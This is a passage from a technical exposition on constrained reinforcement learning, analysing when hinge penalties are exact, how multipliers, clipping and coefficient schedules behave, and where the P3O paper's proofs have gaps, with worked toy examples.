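$$\lambda^*\;\le\;\frac{J_R(\pi^*)-J_R(\bar\pi)}{d-J_C(\bar\pi)}.$$

The numerator is how much less reward the safe policy earns than the best permitted policy, and the denominator is how far the safe policy's cost is below the limit. At the fork with a limit of 10, the detour earns 100 at zero cost and the best permitted policy earns 140. The bound is therefore 40/10 = 4, which equals the multiplier.

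We don't know $J_R(\pi^*)$ before training, but we can use any upper bound on it instead. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, no policy can earn more than 100, so if a safe policy has 5 units of room, any $\kappa$ above 20 is large enough. At the fork we could use 180, the reward for always taking the fast lane, which raises the bound on $\kappa$ from 4 to 8. This bound becomes much looser when the safe policy has little room. With a limit of 1, the same substitution gives a bound of 80, although the multiplier is still 4.

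With several constraints, we need a policy that is strictly below every limit. Each limit's multiplier is then at most the reward this policy gives up divided by its margin below that limit. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) uses a bound of this type in its convergence proof, capping the sum of the multipliers at $2/\varphi$, where $\varphi$ corresponds to the margin. A penalty that sums hinges needs only a bound on the largest multiplier, since $\kappa$ only has to exceed that one.

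### What happens below the threshold

Consider a one-step problem with one state and two actions. Action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, and action B has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1. If the policy picks B with probability $p$, the expected reward is $1+2p$ and the expected cost is $p$. Under a cost limit of 0.25, the best policy has $p=0.25$ and an expected reward of 1.5. Raising the limit by a small amount raises the best expected reward by twice that amount, so $\lambda^*=2$. With action A as the safe policy, the bound is also $(1.5-1)/0.25=2$.

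The hinge-penalized reward is $1+2p-\kappa\max(0,\,p-0.25)$. Above the limit, it changes at a rate of $2-\kappa$ as $p$ rises.

| $\kappa$ | Penalized reward at $p=0.25$ | Penalized reward at $p=1$ | Best $p$ | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.575 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | any from 0.25 to 1 | 0 to 0.75 |
| 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.425 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
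| 20 | 1.5 | −12 | 0.25 | 0 |

A coefficient of 1.9 is 95% of the threshold, but the optimal policy is the same as with no penalty, so the violation is just as large. In the example of minimizing $(x-2)^2$, half the necessary coefficient removed half of the violation, because the loss was curved and each further unit of violation reduced it by less than the one before. Here every unit improves the objective by the same amount, so if the first unit's improvement exceeds its penalty, every other unit's does too.

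A fixed weight on cost is worse still. As in the fork example, the best policy is optimal only at the weight where all policies tie, which is 2 here.

With more actions, the violation falls in steps as $\kappa$ rises. If we add an action C with a reward of 2.6 and a cost of 0.5, moving from A to C gains 3.2 units of reward per unit of cost, while moving from C to B gains only 0.8. Under the limit of 0.25, the best policy now mixes A and C equally, and the multiplier is 3.2. A coefficient below 0.8 leaves the policy at B with a violation of 0.75, one between 0.8 and 3.2 moves it to C with a violation of 0.25, and one above 3.2 removes the violation.

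This makes tuning by trial and error harder. Someone who raises $\kappa$ from 1 to 3 in this problem sees no change in the final cost and might conclude that the penalty has stopped working, although a slightly larger coefficient would be enough. Training can also hide the fact that the coefficient is too small. With two actions and $\kappa=1.9$, the penalized reward rises only 0.1 per unit of $p$ above the limit, compared with 2 below it. The cost may then rise so slowly that a short run ends close to the limit.

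### When the network can't represent every policy

The zero-gap theorem applies when any policy is allowed, but training searches only the policies that a network can represent, which can raise the threshold. Suppose the policy in the two-action problem has to be deterministic, so $p$ is either 0 or 1. Only $p=0$ meets the limit, with a reward of 1. The penalized reward at $p=1$ is $3-0.75\kappa$, so the hinge is exact only for $\kappa>2.67$. The multiplier that minimizes the Lagrangian bound is still 2, but the bound there is 1.5, leaving a duality gap of 0.5. A coefficient of 2.5 is therefore too small for deterministic policies, although it would be enough for the full set.

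Paternain and colleagues bound the gap for policy classes that can closely approximate every policy. They call a class $\epsilon$-universal if, for any policy, it contains another whose action probabilities differ from that policy's by at most $\epsilon$ in total in every state. The two policies' frequencies then differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total. At $\gamma=0.99$, a mismatch of 0.001 in the action probabilities can shift the frequencies by up to 0.1.

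Their theorem bounds the loss in value by

$$\big(B_R+\lambda_\epsilon^*B_C\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_R$ and $B_C$ are the largest reward and cost per step, and $\lambda_\epsilon^*$ is the multiplier of a slightly tighter problem. This fits rewards averaged per step. For discounted totals, which are $1/(1-\gamma)$ times larger, the same reasoning needs another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

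Their experiment shows the effect on a small scale. An agent on a grid earns 10 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step outside it. It can cross a river by a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one, and it must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. Forcing groups of neighboring squares to share action probabilities made the policy coarser and increased the duality gap. With very large groups, the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

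The theorem may not cover ordinary networks for continuous control. As Paternain and colleagues point out, these usually output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. A Gaussian over steering angles can't split a robot's runs evenly between two lanes without steering some of them toward the barrier in between. For such policies, the multiplier is a guide to how large the coefficient must be, but the actual threshold may be higher.

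### How much margin an inexact optimizer needs

PPO doesn't find exact optima. Suppose training ends at a policy $\pi$ with violation $h>0$, whose penalized reward is within $e$ of the best possible. For $\kappa>\lambda^*$ the best possible value is $J_R(\pi^*)$, so

$$J_R(\pi)-\kappa h\;\ge\;J_R(\pi^*)-e .$$

The multiplier inequality gives $J_R(\pi)\le J_R(\pi^*)+\lambda^*h$. Combining the two, we get

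$$h\;\le\;\frac{e}{\kappa-\lambda^*}.$$

*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) proves the same bound for a wider class of problems. The bound is tight in the two-action problem, where a policy that exceeds the limit by $h$ loses exactly $(\kappa-2)h$ in penalized reward.

| $\kappa$ | Margin $\kappa-\lambda^*$ | Largest violation for $e=0.01$ | Largest violation for $e=0.1$ |
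|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.00056 | 0.0056 |

At $\kappa=2.1$ and $e=0.1$, the bound is useless because it is larger than 0.75, the most by which any policy can exceed the limit. An optimizer accurate only to within $e$ might return the policy that always chooses B, even though the penalty is exact. Doubling $\kappa$ reduces the worst-case violation to about 0.05.

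The table's ninefold advantage for $\kappa=20$ over $\kappa=4$ holds only if the optimizer reaches the same $e$ with both. If noisy updates instead leave $p$ anywhere within 0.02 of the limit, the violation can be up to 0.02 whatever the coefficient, while $e$ is at most 0.04 for $\kappa=4$ and up to 0.36 for $\kappa=20$. So a larger margin helps when the optimizer stops short on a nearly flat objective, but does little when noise moves $p$ around the limit.

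### Rescaling changes the threshold

The multiplier is a rate of exchange between reward and cost, so it depends on the units of both. PPO programs often divide the advantages in a batch by their standard deviation. Dividing the reward advantages by $\sigma_R$ divides the multiplier by $\sigma_R$, and dividing the cost advantages and the cost limit by $\sigma_C$ multiplies it by $\sigma_C$. The condition for exactness becomes

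$$\kappa\;>\;\lambda^*\,\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_R}.$$

In the two-action problem at $p=0.25$, the standard deviations are 0.87 for reward and 0.43 for cost, so the threshold falls from 2 to 1. The threshold would also be 1 at the fork, because with only two options reward and cost vary in fixed proportion. In larger tasks it has no fixed value. For example, if a robot's advantages have standard deviations of $\sigma_R=0.2$ for reward and $\sigma_C=2$ for cost, a multiplier of 2 becomes a threshold of 20.

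A fixed coefficient $\kappa$ in a rescaled loss therefore acts like a coefficient of $\kappa\,\sigma_R/\sigma_C$ in the original units, and this value changes from batch to batch. In the example just given, $\kappa=20$ acts like a coefficient of 2. If the robot later learns to avoid most hazards and $\sigma_C$ falls to 0.2, the same setting acts like a coefficient of 20. This is one reason a value that works in one program may fail in another that normalizes differently.

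The discount factor has a similar effect. The update problem maximizes the average reward advantage per step but limits the total discounted cost. Raising the limit by 1 then improves the objective by only $(1-\gamma)\lambda^*$. At $\gamma=0.99$, a multiplier of 2 for the discounted totals becomes 0.02. We can compare two coefficients only if we know whether each program uses totals or per-step averages.

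### Every update has its own multiplier

The multiplier discussed so far is for the whole problem, but the exactness theorems for P3O and its relatives concern a single update, which starts from the current policy and allows only small changes. If the current policy is far below the limit, the limit doesn't bind in that update, so the update's multiplier is zero. In other updates, the multiplier can be much larger than the whole problem's.

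Suppose a robot passes two junctions on each run, and each junction has a shortcut with a cost of 1. The first shortcut adds 1 to the reward and the second adds 10. The robot currently takes both, so its cost is 2, and the limit is 1.7. Over the whole of training, the best way to meet the limit is to take the first shortcut only 70% of the time while still taking the second every time. The multiplier is the reward lost per unit of cost removed, which is 1 here.

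Now suppose one update can lower each probability by at most 0.2. Lowering the first shortcut's probability can then provide only 0.2 of the required 0.3 reduction in cost. The remaining 0.1 has to come from the second shortcut, where removing each unit of cost loses 10 units of reward, so the multiplier for this update is 10. With $\kappa=5$, the update lowers the first probability to 0.8, leaves the second unchanged, and ends with a cost of 1.8. The next update lowers the first probability to 0.7, which brings the cost to the limit of 1.7.

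To make every update exact, a fixed coefficient has to exceed the largest multiplier that occurs during training. The example shows that falling short in one update may only delay compliance. That delay matters if the robot has to be safe while it learns. If $\kappa$ is below the multiplier of the whole problem, however, later updates can't be counted on to correct the violation, because the violating policy is then the one with the highest penalized reward. (Some updates can't meet the limit at all, whatever the coefficient.)

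### Convergence results for the quadratic and the exact penalty

The bounds above assume that an optimizer gets close to the best penalized policy. Wolf and colleagues prove that a policy-gradient method can do so in a related problem. Their agent has no external reward and aims to explore as evenly as possible by maximizing the entropy of the frequencies $\rho(s,a)$. The constraint can be any smooth convex function of these frequencies, such as an expected cost or a distance from an expert's behavior.

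Entropy isn't a sum of per-step rewards, so the usual value functions don't apply. At each iteration, the algorithm runs the policy, estimates the frequencies, and computes how a small change in each frequency would affect the penalized objective. It then uses these sensitivities as rewards in an ordinary policy-gradient step.

The proof uses what Wolf and colleagues call hidden convexity, which means that the problem is convex in the frequencies but not in the policy's parameters. Mixing a little of the optimal frequencies into the current policy's frequencies improves the penalized objective. If nearby parameters produce that mixture, the current policy can't be a bad local optimum. The proof therefore assumes that the map from parameters to frequencies has a well-behaved local inverse. Wolf and colleagues verify this assumption for a finite problem in which the policy has separate parameters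 for every state and action, the parameters stay within bounds, and every state has some chance of being the starting state. They don't verify it for neural networks.

#### The quadratic penalty

Their algorithm uses $\beta\max(0,g)^2$, with $\beta$ for the coefficient, because the proof requires a smooth objective. For any $\beta$, it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best penalized value. To bring both the violation and the error in the original objective below $\varepsilon$ in expectation, they set

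$$\beta=\frac{(\lambda^*+1)\big(\lambda^*+\sqrt{\lambda^{*2}+2}\big)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\lambda^*=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about 1,335. The number of runs needed grows as $\varepsilon^{-6}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many runs. The guarantee applies to the final policy, whereas an earlier method for the same problem had guarantees only for averages over training. The guarantee for the final policy requires a zero duality gap with a finite multiplier, which is weaker than the Slater condition.

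Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, derive the quadratic penalty differently, by subtracting $\frac{\omega}{2}\lambda^2$ from the Lagrangian to discourage large multipliers. For a violation $h$, the worst-case multiplier is then $h/\omega$, and substituting it gives a penalty of $h^2/(2\omega)$. In the two-action problem, the optimum under this penalty exceeds the limit by $2\omega$, an example of the bias they accept in return for stable convergence. Capping the multiplier at $\kappa$ instead of subtracting this term gives the hinge penalty $\kappa h$.

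#### The exact penalty

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues analyze the hinge for general problems with hidden convexity. Their method adds a term to the loss that keeps each new solution near the previous one, then solves the resulting problem approximately. A coefficient of at least $2\lambda^*+2$ brings both errors below $\varepsilon$. This minimum is 6 when $\lambda^*=2$, and it doesn't grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. It exceeds the threshold by $\lambda^*+2$, which provides the margin the previous bound requires.

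| Objective and constraint | Penalty | Coefficient | Gradient evaluations, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Quadratic | grows as $1/\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| Possibly non-smooth | Quadratic | grows as $1/\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ |
| Possibly non-smooth | Hinge | $2\lambda^*+2$ | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |

So the hinge has a better guarantee than the quadratic penalty when the functions already have kinks, but a worse one when they are smooth. All three rates assume exact gradients. The theorem for learning from sampled runs covers only the quadratic penalty, and neither analysis includes PPO's clipping. The results support the size of P3O's coefficient more than its training procedure.

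#### Experiments with oversized coefficients

Wolf and colleagues tested the quadratic penalty on FrozenLake, a grid with four holes, using ten random seeds. Each visit to a hole cost 50, every other step cost −0.001, and the average cost had to be zero or less. That allows the agent to spend about 2 steps in 100,000 in a hole. Once the coefficient was large enough to enforce the limit, raising it further barely changed the final entropy but slowed training:

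| $\beta$ | Epochs to convergence (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2,200 |
| 0.01 | 2,800 |
| 0.1 | 3,500 |
| 1 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 7,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 |

Increasing the coefficient 20,000-fold made training take about 4.5 times as long. This is far less than the theory allows, since the number of runs needed for a fixed accuracy can grow with the cube of $\beta$. The coefficients that worked are also far below the theoretical ones, partly because entering a hole is penalized so heavily.

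When the researchers reduced the cost of a hole from 50 to 2, they needed larger coefficients for similar results, and they tested values about 25 times as high. They needed larger coefficients because dividing the cost by 25 makes the multiplier 25 times as large. A quadratic penalty with 25 times the coefficient then leaves about the same violation in units of cost, but each unit now represents 25 times as many visits to holes. To keep the penalty for a given number of visits unchanged, the coefficient would have to be 25 times as large with a hinge penalty and 625 times as large with a quadratic one.

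They also compared their method with a tuned primal-dual algorithm, which adjusts a multiplier during training. Over the last 1,000 epochs on the grid, the fixed quadratic penalty kept the constraint value at or below 0.01 at 92% of the saved checkpoints, compared with 51% for the primal-dual algorithm. On a task where a cart swings up a pole without leaving a strip of track, the figures over the last 500 epochs were 94% and 53%, with five seeds. The cart task has continuous states and actions, which their theory does not cover.

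## How P3O builds the penalty into a clipped loss

Zhang and colleagues derive P3O's training loss from a constrained policy update in three steps. They first replace the cost limit with a hinge penalty, then average over the old policy's states instead of the new policy's, and finally clip the probability ratios. They prove one theorem about the first step and one about the second, but neither applies to the clipped loss that P3O minimizes.

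### The constrained update and its hinge form

Zhang and colleagues write the update problem as a minimization over the network's parameters $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi,\,a\sim\pi_k}\big[-r(\theta)A_R\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi,\,a\sim\pi_k}\big[r(\theta)A_C\big]+(1-\gamma)\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)\le 0 .$$

Here $A_R$ and $A_C$ are the reward and cost advantages of the current policy $\pi_k$. The actions now come from $\pi_k$, but the states still come from the new policy.

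The factor $1-\gamma$ puts the constraint on the same per-step scale as the objective, so the multiplier is the same $\lambda^*$ as in the original problem, which is stated in totals. If only the objective were a per-step average, the multiplier would be $(1-\gamma)\lambda^*$.

The problem also has no limit on step size. By the performance difference lemma, the objective is the exact change in reward and the constraint uses the exact cost of the new policy, up to the common factor, so solving the problem once would solve the constrained Markov decision process.

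The hinge form moves the constraint into the objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi,\,a\sim\pi_k}\big[-r(\theta)A_R\big]+\kappa\sum_i\max\Big\{0,\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi,\,a\sim\pi_k}\big[r(\theta)A_{C_i}\big]+(1-\gamma)\big(J_{C_i}(\pi_k)-d_i\big)\Big\}.$$

The sum runs over the costs, each with its own limit.

### Theorem 1 and the gaps in its proof

Zhang and colleagues claim in Theorem 1 that the constrained update and its hinge form have the same optimal solutions whenever $\kappa$ is at least the largest multiplier. The proof, in their supplement, has two parts.

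The first part is an argument that the constrained optimum $\bar\theta$ also minimizes the hinge form, using the chain of inequalities from the convex case. The penalized loss at any $\theta$ is at least the Lagrangian at $\theta$, which is at least the Lagrangian at $\bar\theta$, which equals the penalized loss at $\bar\theta$. The second inequality requires $\bar\theta$ to minimize the Lagrangian over all $\theta$.

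Zhang and colleagues justify that step with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. These require the Lagrangian to have zero gradient at $\bar\theta$. A point with zero gradient is a global minimum if the problem is convex, but for a neural network it can also be a saddle point or a maximum.

The robot that earns 1 for turning left at two junctions in a row shows the difference. Suppose that turning left at the first junction now costs 1, the cost limit is 0.5, and we ignore discounting. If the network can't tell the junctions apart, the robot turns left with the same probability $x$ at both. The expected reward is $x^2$ and the expected cost is $x$, so the best permitted policy has $x=0.5$ and a reward of 0.25. The reward rises at a rate of 1 at that point, so the multiplier is 1. The Lagrangian, $-x^2+(x-0.5)$, has zero slope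 at $x=0.5$, but that point is its maximum.

Theorem 1 would allow $\kappa=1.2$ here. With that coefficient, the penalized reward is 0.25 at $x=0.5$ and $1-0.6=0.4$ at $x=1$. The hinge form is therefore highest for a robot that always turns left, at twice the permitted cost. The penalty is exact only when $\kappa$ is above 1.5.

If the network can distinguish the junctions, the robot always turns left at the second one and earns 0.5, its best permitted reward. The multiplier is still 1, and $\kappa=1.2$ is now enough. This fits the zero-gap result of Paternain and colleagues. When every policy is available, the best permitted policy maximizes $J_R-\lambda^*(J_C-d)$, which is the step missing from the proof. Theorem 1 therefore needs either an unrestricted set of policies or an assumption that the optimum minimizes the Lagrangian.

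The second part of the proof argues that no minimizer of the hinge form violates a limit. Zhang and colleagues suppose that some infeasible $\tilde\theta$ is a minimizer, and derive

$$P_\kappa(\bar\theta)\;\le\;P_\kappa(\tilde\theta),$$

where $P_\kappa$ is the penalized loss. They call this a contradiction, but the inequality is weak, so the two points may tie. With $\kappa$ strictly above every multiplier, the last step of their chain becomes strict and the contradiction is real. With $\kappa$ equal to the largest multiplier, the solution sets can differ, as they do at the fork when $\kappa=4$.

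Later work repeats the weak inequality, including the main theorem of Milosevic and colleagues. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) also uses it and adds the Slater condition. This gap matters less in practice than the other one, because a slightly larger coefficient closes it, while the other can raise the threshold by an unknown amount.

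P3O's hinge penalty doesn't need an infinite coefficient when the Lagrangian condition holds. Even in the two-junction example, where the condition fails, a coefficient above 1.5 is enough. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *PPO-EAL* that penalty methods such as P3O need very large or infinite coefficients to be equivalent to the constrained problem, but that is true of a quadratic penalty, not the hinge.

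### States from the old policy

Zhang and colleagues next replace $\rho_\pi$ with $\rho_{\pi_k}$ in both terms of the hinge form, the same substitution that CPO makes. Theorem 2 bounds the resulting error in the loss. The supplement gives the full expression:

$$\text{error}\;\le\;(1+\kappa m)\,\frac{\gamma\,E\,\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of costs, and $\delta$ is the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one, averaged over the states the old policy visits. $E$ is the largest absolute value that the new policy's average advantage takes in any state, for the reward or any cost.

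The proof applies the bound of Achiam and colleagues to each term, which limits the error in the reward term and in each cost estimate to $\gamma E\sqrt{2\delta}/(1-\gamma)$. The hinge has a slope of at most 1, so it can't enlarge an error, and $\kappa$ multiplies the error of each cost. Adding these errors gives the factor $1+\kappa m$.

With Zhang and colleagues' settings ($\kappa=20$, $\gamma=0.99$ and a KL limit of $\delta=0.01$), the bound for a single cost is about $294E$. This is very loose, because the reward term in the loss averages quantities no larger than $E$ and so can't exceed $E$.

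We can get a better bound without Theorem 2. Each average lies between $-E$ and $E$ whichever states we average over, so switching states can change it by at most $2E$. The whole loss therefore changes by at most $2(1+\kappa m)E$, which is $42E$ here. Theorem 2 gives a tighter bound only when $\delta$ is below about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the KL limit in the experiments.

The bound shows that the error vanishes as the new policy approaches the old one. The error shrinks faster than $\sqrt\delta$ because $E$ also shrinks, since the old policy's average advantage is zero in every state. This is a good reason to keep updates small. But we can't use the bound to determine how large the error is at any practical setting, or which $\kappa$ is best.

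Zhang and colleagues conclude from Theorem 2 that too large a $\kappa$ makes performance worse. That doesn't follow, because an upper bound on the error can grow while the error itself stays small. The bound includes the factor $\kappa$ because the penalty multiplies any error in the cost estimate by $\kappa$. The estimate itself doesn't get worse as $\kappa$ rises. For one cost, the estimate's error is at most about $14E$ per step, or $1400E$ in total discounted cost, the same figure as in CPO's guarantee. Noisy steps around the hinge's kink are a better argument against a very large $\kappa$.

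Achiam and colleagues had already found that these bounds are loose. They describe an update that subtracts a multiple of the square root of the KL divergence from the objective and adds another multiple of it to the cost. This update guarantees that the reward never falls and the limits always hold, but its steps are too small to be useful when the discount factor is near 1, so they replaced the square-root terms with a fixed trust region. P3O uses clipping for the same purpose. In both algorithms, the theory gives a reason to take small steps but doesn't determine their size.

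Theorem 1 doesn't cover the problem that uses the old policy's states, but exactness is easier to prove for this problem. With the states fixed, the average advantage is linear in the new policy's action probabilities, so the convex theorem applies if we can choose the probabilities in every state freely. Milosevic and colleagues use this convexity for their update, which also limits the KL divergence. The relevant multiplier is now the one for the single update.

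### Why the cost term takes a maximum

The last step clips both terms. P3O's loss is

$$L^{\text{P3O}}(\theta)=L_R^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)+\kappa\sum_i\max\big\{0,\,L_{C_i}^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)\big\},$$

$$L_R^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\min\{r(\theta)A_R,\;\text{clip}(r(\theta),1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_R\}\big],$$

$$L_{C_i}^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{r(\theta)A_{C_i},\;\text{clip}(r(\theta),1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_{C_i}\}\big]+(1-\gamma)\big(J_{C_i}(\pi_k)-d_i\big).$$

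All the averages are over the old policy's states and actions. The reward term is the negative of PPO's clipped surrogate. Schulman and colleagues took the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms so that clipping could only lower the estimate of the reward. For a cost, the pessimistic estimate is the higher one, so the cost term uses a maximum instead. The two terms of the loss have the same form, since $-\min(x,y)=\max(-x,-y)$.

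We can see the effect on the robot that takes the fast lane with probability 0.4. Its cost advantages are +12 for the fast lane and −8 for the detour. With a clip width of 0.2, the cost term has these values:

| Sampled action | Cost advantage | Ratio | Ratio × advantage | Clipped ratio × advantage | Value in the cost term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast lane | +12 | 1.25 | 15 | 14.4 | 15 |
| Fast lane | +12 | 0.75 | 9 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
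| Detour | −8 | 0.75 | −6 | −6.4 | −6 |
| Detour | −8 | 1.25 | −10 | −9.6 | −9.6 |

In the second and fourth rows, the policy has moved toward lower cost and left the band. The value is flat there, so the loss does not push the policy further using the same data. In the other two rows, the policy has moved toward higher cost, and the term keeps its full slope, which pulls the policy back.

If the loss took the minimum instead, the fast lane's term would stay at 14.4 once its ratio passed 1.2, however likely the fast lane became. The penalty would then stop discouraging the behavior it should prevent.

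Hazra et al. print a version of the formula that takes the larger of the ratio and the clipped ratio before multiplying by the advantage. For positive cost advantages, the result is the same as P3O's. For negative ones, it is the smaller of the two products, where P3O takes the larger. If the detour's ratio falls to 0.5, P3O's term is −4, while the printed formula gives −6.4 and is flat, so those samples would give no correction to a robot that was giving up its safe route. Ding et al. and Milosevic et al. use the same maximum as P3O.

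The cost loss also contains the current policy's excess cost over the limit, $(1-\gamma)(J_C(\pi_k)-d)$. At the start of an update, every ratio is 1 and the advantages average to zero, so the cost loss equals this excess. If the current policy is over the limit, the hinge penalty is active from the first gradient step. If the policy is under the limit, the first steps are ordinary PPO steps, and the penalty becomes active only if the predicted cost passes the limit during the update.

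While the hinge is active, the excess is a constant, so it doesn't affect the gradient. The penalty pushes a policy that exceeds its limit by 100 no harder than one that exceeds it by 1, if their advantages are the same.

### The constraint that the clipped loss enforces

Zhang and colleagues don't analyze the clipped loss, but we can derive what its hinge enforces. The derivation assumes exact advantages, a finite number of states and actions, and a policy whose action probabilities we can set separately in each state.

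The clipped term equals $\max\{rA_C,(1-\epsilon)A_C\}$ when the cost advantage is positive and $\max\{rA_C,(1+\epsilon)A_C\}$ when it is negative. Both are convex in the ratio $r$ because each is the maximum of a linear function of $r$ and a constant. The terms of the reward loss are convex for the same reason. Since the ratio is proportional to the new policy's probability of the action, both losses are convex in the action probabilities.

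Minimizing $L_R^{\text{CLIP}}$ subject to $L_C^{\text{CLIP}}\le 0$ is a convex problem in the policy's action probabilities. If some policy makes $L_C^{\text{CLIP}}$ strictly negative, the theorem for convex problems applies, and P3O's hinge is exact for this clipped problem at any $\kappa$ above the problem's Lagrange multiplier. The result doesn't extend to the parameters of a neural network, because the probability ratio isn't linear in them.

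The clipped constraint is stricter than the unclipped one evaluated on states from the old policy. The maximum is never below $rA_C$, so the clipped estimate of the cost is never below the unclipped estimate, and any policy that meets the clipped constraint also meets the unclipped one.

Suppose the robot at the fork takes the fast lane with probability $p=0.59$. Its cost is 11.8, and the limit is 10. Moving to $p=0.5$ would meet the limit exactly, but it would raise the detour's probability from 0.41 to 0.5, a ratio of 1.22, just outside the clipping band. The clipped loss leaves out the part of the increase beyond the band, so it gives a cost of 10.09, still above the limit. The solution to the clipped problem is therefore $p\approx0.489$, where the true cost is 9.77.

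The multiplier is also higher, at about 9.8 for this update compared with 4 for the whole problem. Once the detour's ratio reaches 1.2, only the fast-lane samples still lower the estimated cost, so each unit of estimated reduction gives up more reward. With $\kappa=5$, the update stops at $p=0.508$, where the cost is 10.16, slightly over the limit. Clipping can therefore leave the policy too cautious or still in violation, depending on $\kappa$. Both errors are small here, and the next update can correct them with new data.

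### When the limit is out of reach

If the current policy is far over its limit, the clipped problem may have no feasible point at all. Clipping lets each cost term fall below its starting value by at most $\epsilon|A_C|$. The advantages average to zero at the start, so

$$L_C^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)\;\ge\;(1-\gamma)\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)-\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[|A_C|\big].$$

The constraint $L_C^{\text{CLIP}}\le0$ can hold only if

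$$(1-\gamma)\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)\;\le\;\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[|A_C|\big].$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a clip width of 0.2 and a cost 25 over the limit, the mean absolute cost advantage must be at least 1.25. Even that may not be enough, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, which may prevent the policy from moving every ratio to the favorable edge of the clip range.

When the condition fails, the hinge stays active however the policy changes during the update. The loss is then $L_R^{\text{CLIP}}+\kappa L_C^{\text{CLIP}}$, with $\kappa$ as a fixed weight on cost. The result therefore depends on the exact value of $\kappa$, which an exact penalty should avoid.

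The fork shows how. Suppose the robot currently takes the fast lane with probability 0.9, so its cost is 18. The cost advantages are +2 for the fast lane and −18 for the detour, with a mean absolute value of 3.6. Clipping allows an estimated reduction of 0.72, but the limit of 10 requires 8. (The factor $1-\gamma$ cancels at the fork, as before.) If the optimizer minimizes the clipped loss fully, the result depends on $\kappa$:

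| $\kappa$ | Fast-lane probability after the update | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.4 to 4 | 0.92 | 18.4 |
| 4 to 40 | 0.88 | 17.6 |
| above 40 | 0.72 | 14.4 |

The detour's ratio is at an edge of the band when $p$ is 0.92 or 0.88, and the fast lane's ratio is at the lower edge when $p$ is 0.72. Between 0.88 and 0.72, lowering $p$ by 0.01 reduces the reward by 0.8 but reduces the clipped cost by only 0.02, because the detour samples no longer affect it. Lowering $p$ in this range is worthwhile only if $\kappa$ is above 40.

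Each update centers the band on the latest policy, so any $\kappa$ above 4 eventually brings the robot back to its limit. Recovery from a large violation takes nine updates with $\kappa=5$, seven with $\kappa=20$ and three with $\kappa=50$, although all three values are equivalent under exactness theorems.

Zhang and colleagues list as strengths that P3O can start from any policy and needs no separate recovery procedure. The derivation partly supports this, since the loss is defined for every policy and, at the fork, the hinge brings the policy back to the limit. But while the policy is returning, P3O is a fixed-weight method, and Theorem 1 provides no basis for choosing the weight.

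### The coefficient schedule and the fixed alternative

Theorem 1 requires a coefficient above a multiplier that nobody knows in advance. Zhang and colleagues offer two ways to choose it. The first is a schedule, which their Algorithm 2 builds into the policy update. Each pass through its loop does the following:

1. Compute the clipped reward loss and the clipped cost losses.
2. Take one gradient step on $L^{\text{P3O}}$.
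3. Multiply $\kappa$ by a constant above 1 ($\rho$ in the paper's notation), but don't let it exceed a cap $\kappa_{\max}$.
4. Stop if the KL divergence from the old policy is outside a chosen range.

Zhang and colleagues call this adaptive tuning. Unlike an adaptive multiplier, though, the coefficient rises at every gradient step until it reaches the cap, whether or not the policy exceeds its limit, and it never falls. The cap also has to be larger than the unknown multiplier, so the user still has to guess a value.

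The penalty coefficient $\kappa$ may reach its cap of 20 early in training. If it starts at 1 and grows by 1% per gradient step, it reaches 20 after about 300 steps. The Ant-Circle experiments used 10 million interactions in batches of 30,000, or about 333 policy updates. With 50 gradient steps per update, $\kappa$ would reach the cap in the sixth or seventh update and stay there for the rest of training. This assumes that $\kappa$ carries over between updates, which the pseudocode doesn't specify. If $\kappa$ resets to a low value at each update, the penalty is weak at the start of every update and stronger at the end.

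The stopping rule restrains step size in addition to clipping. The experiments used a KL divergence range of 0 to 0.01, but only the upper bound has any effect because KL divergence can't be negative. The check comes after the gradient step, so the policy that crosses the bound becomes the next policy.

This rule can end an update well before the clipped loss reaches its minimum. When a robot's probability of taking the fast lane rises from 0.4 to 0.47, the KL divergence at the fork is already 0.01, but the fast lane's ratio is only about 1.18. If the policy changed this much in every state, the update would stop before any ratio left the band. In the recovery example, the move from 0.9 to 0.72 has a KL divergence of about 0.13 at the fork. Because the rule averages over all the states in the batch, it would permit this move only if the policy changed very little in most other states. The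 exactness results apply only at the minimum of the penalized loss, which an update that stops early hasn't reached.

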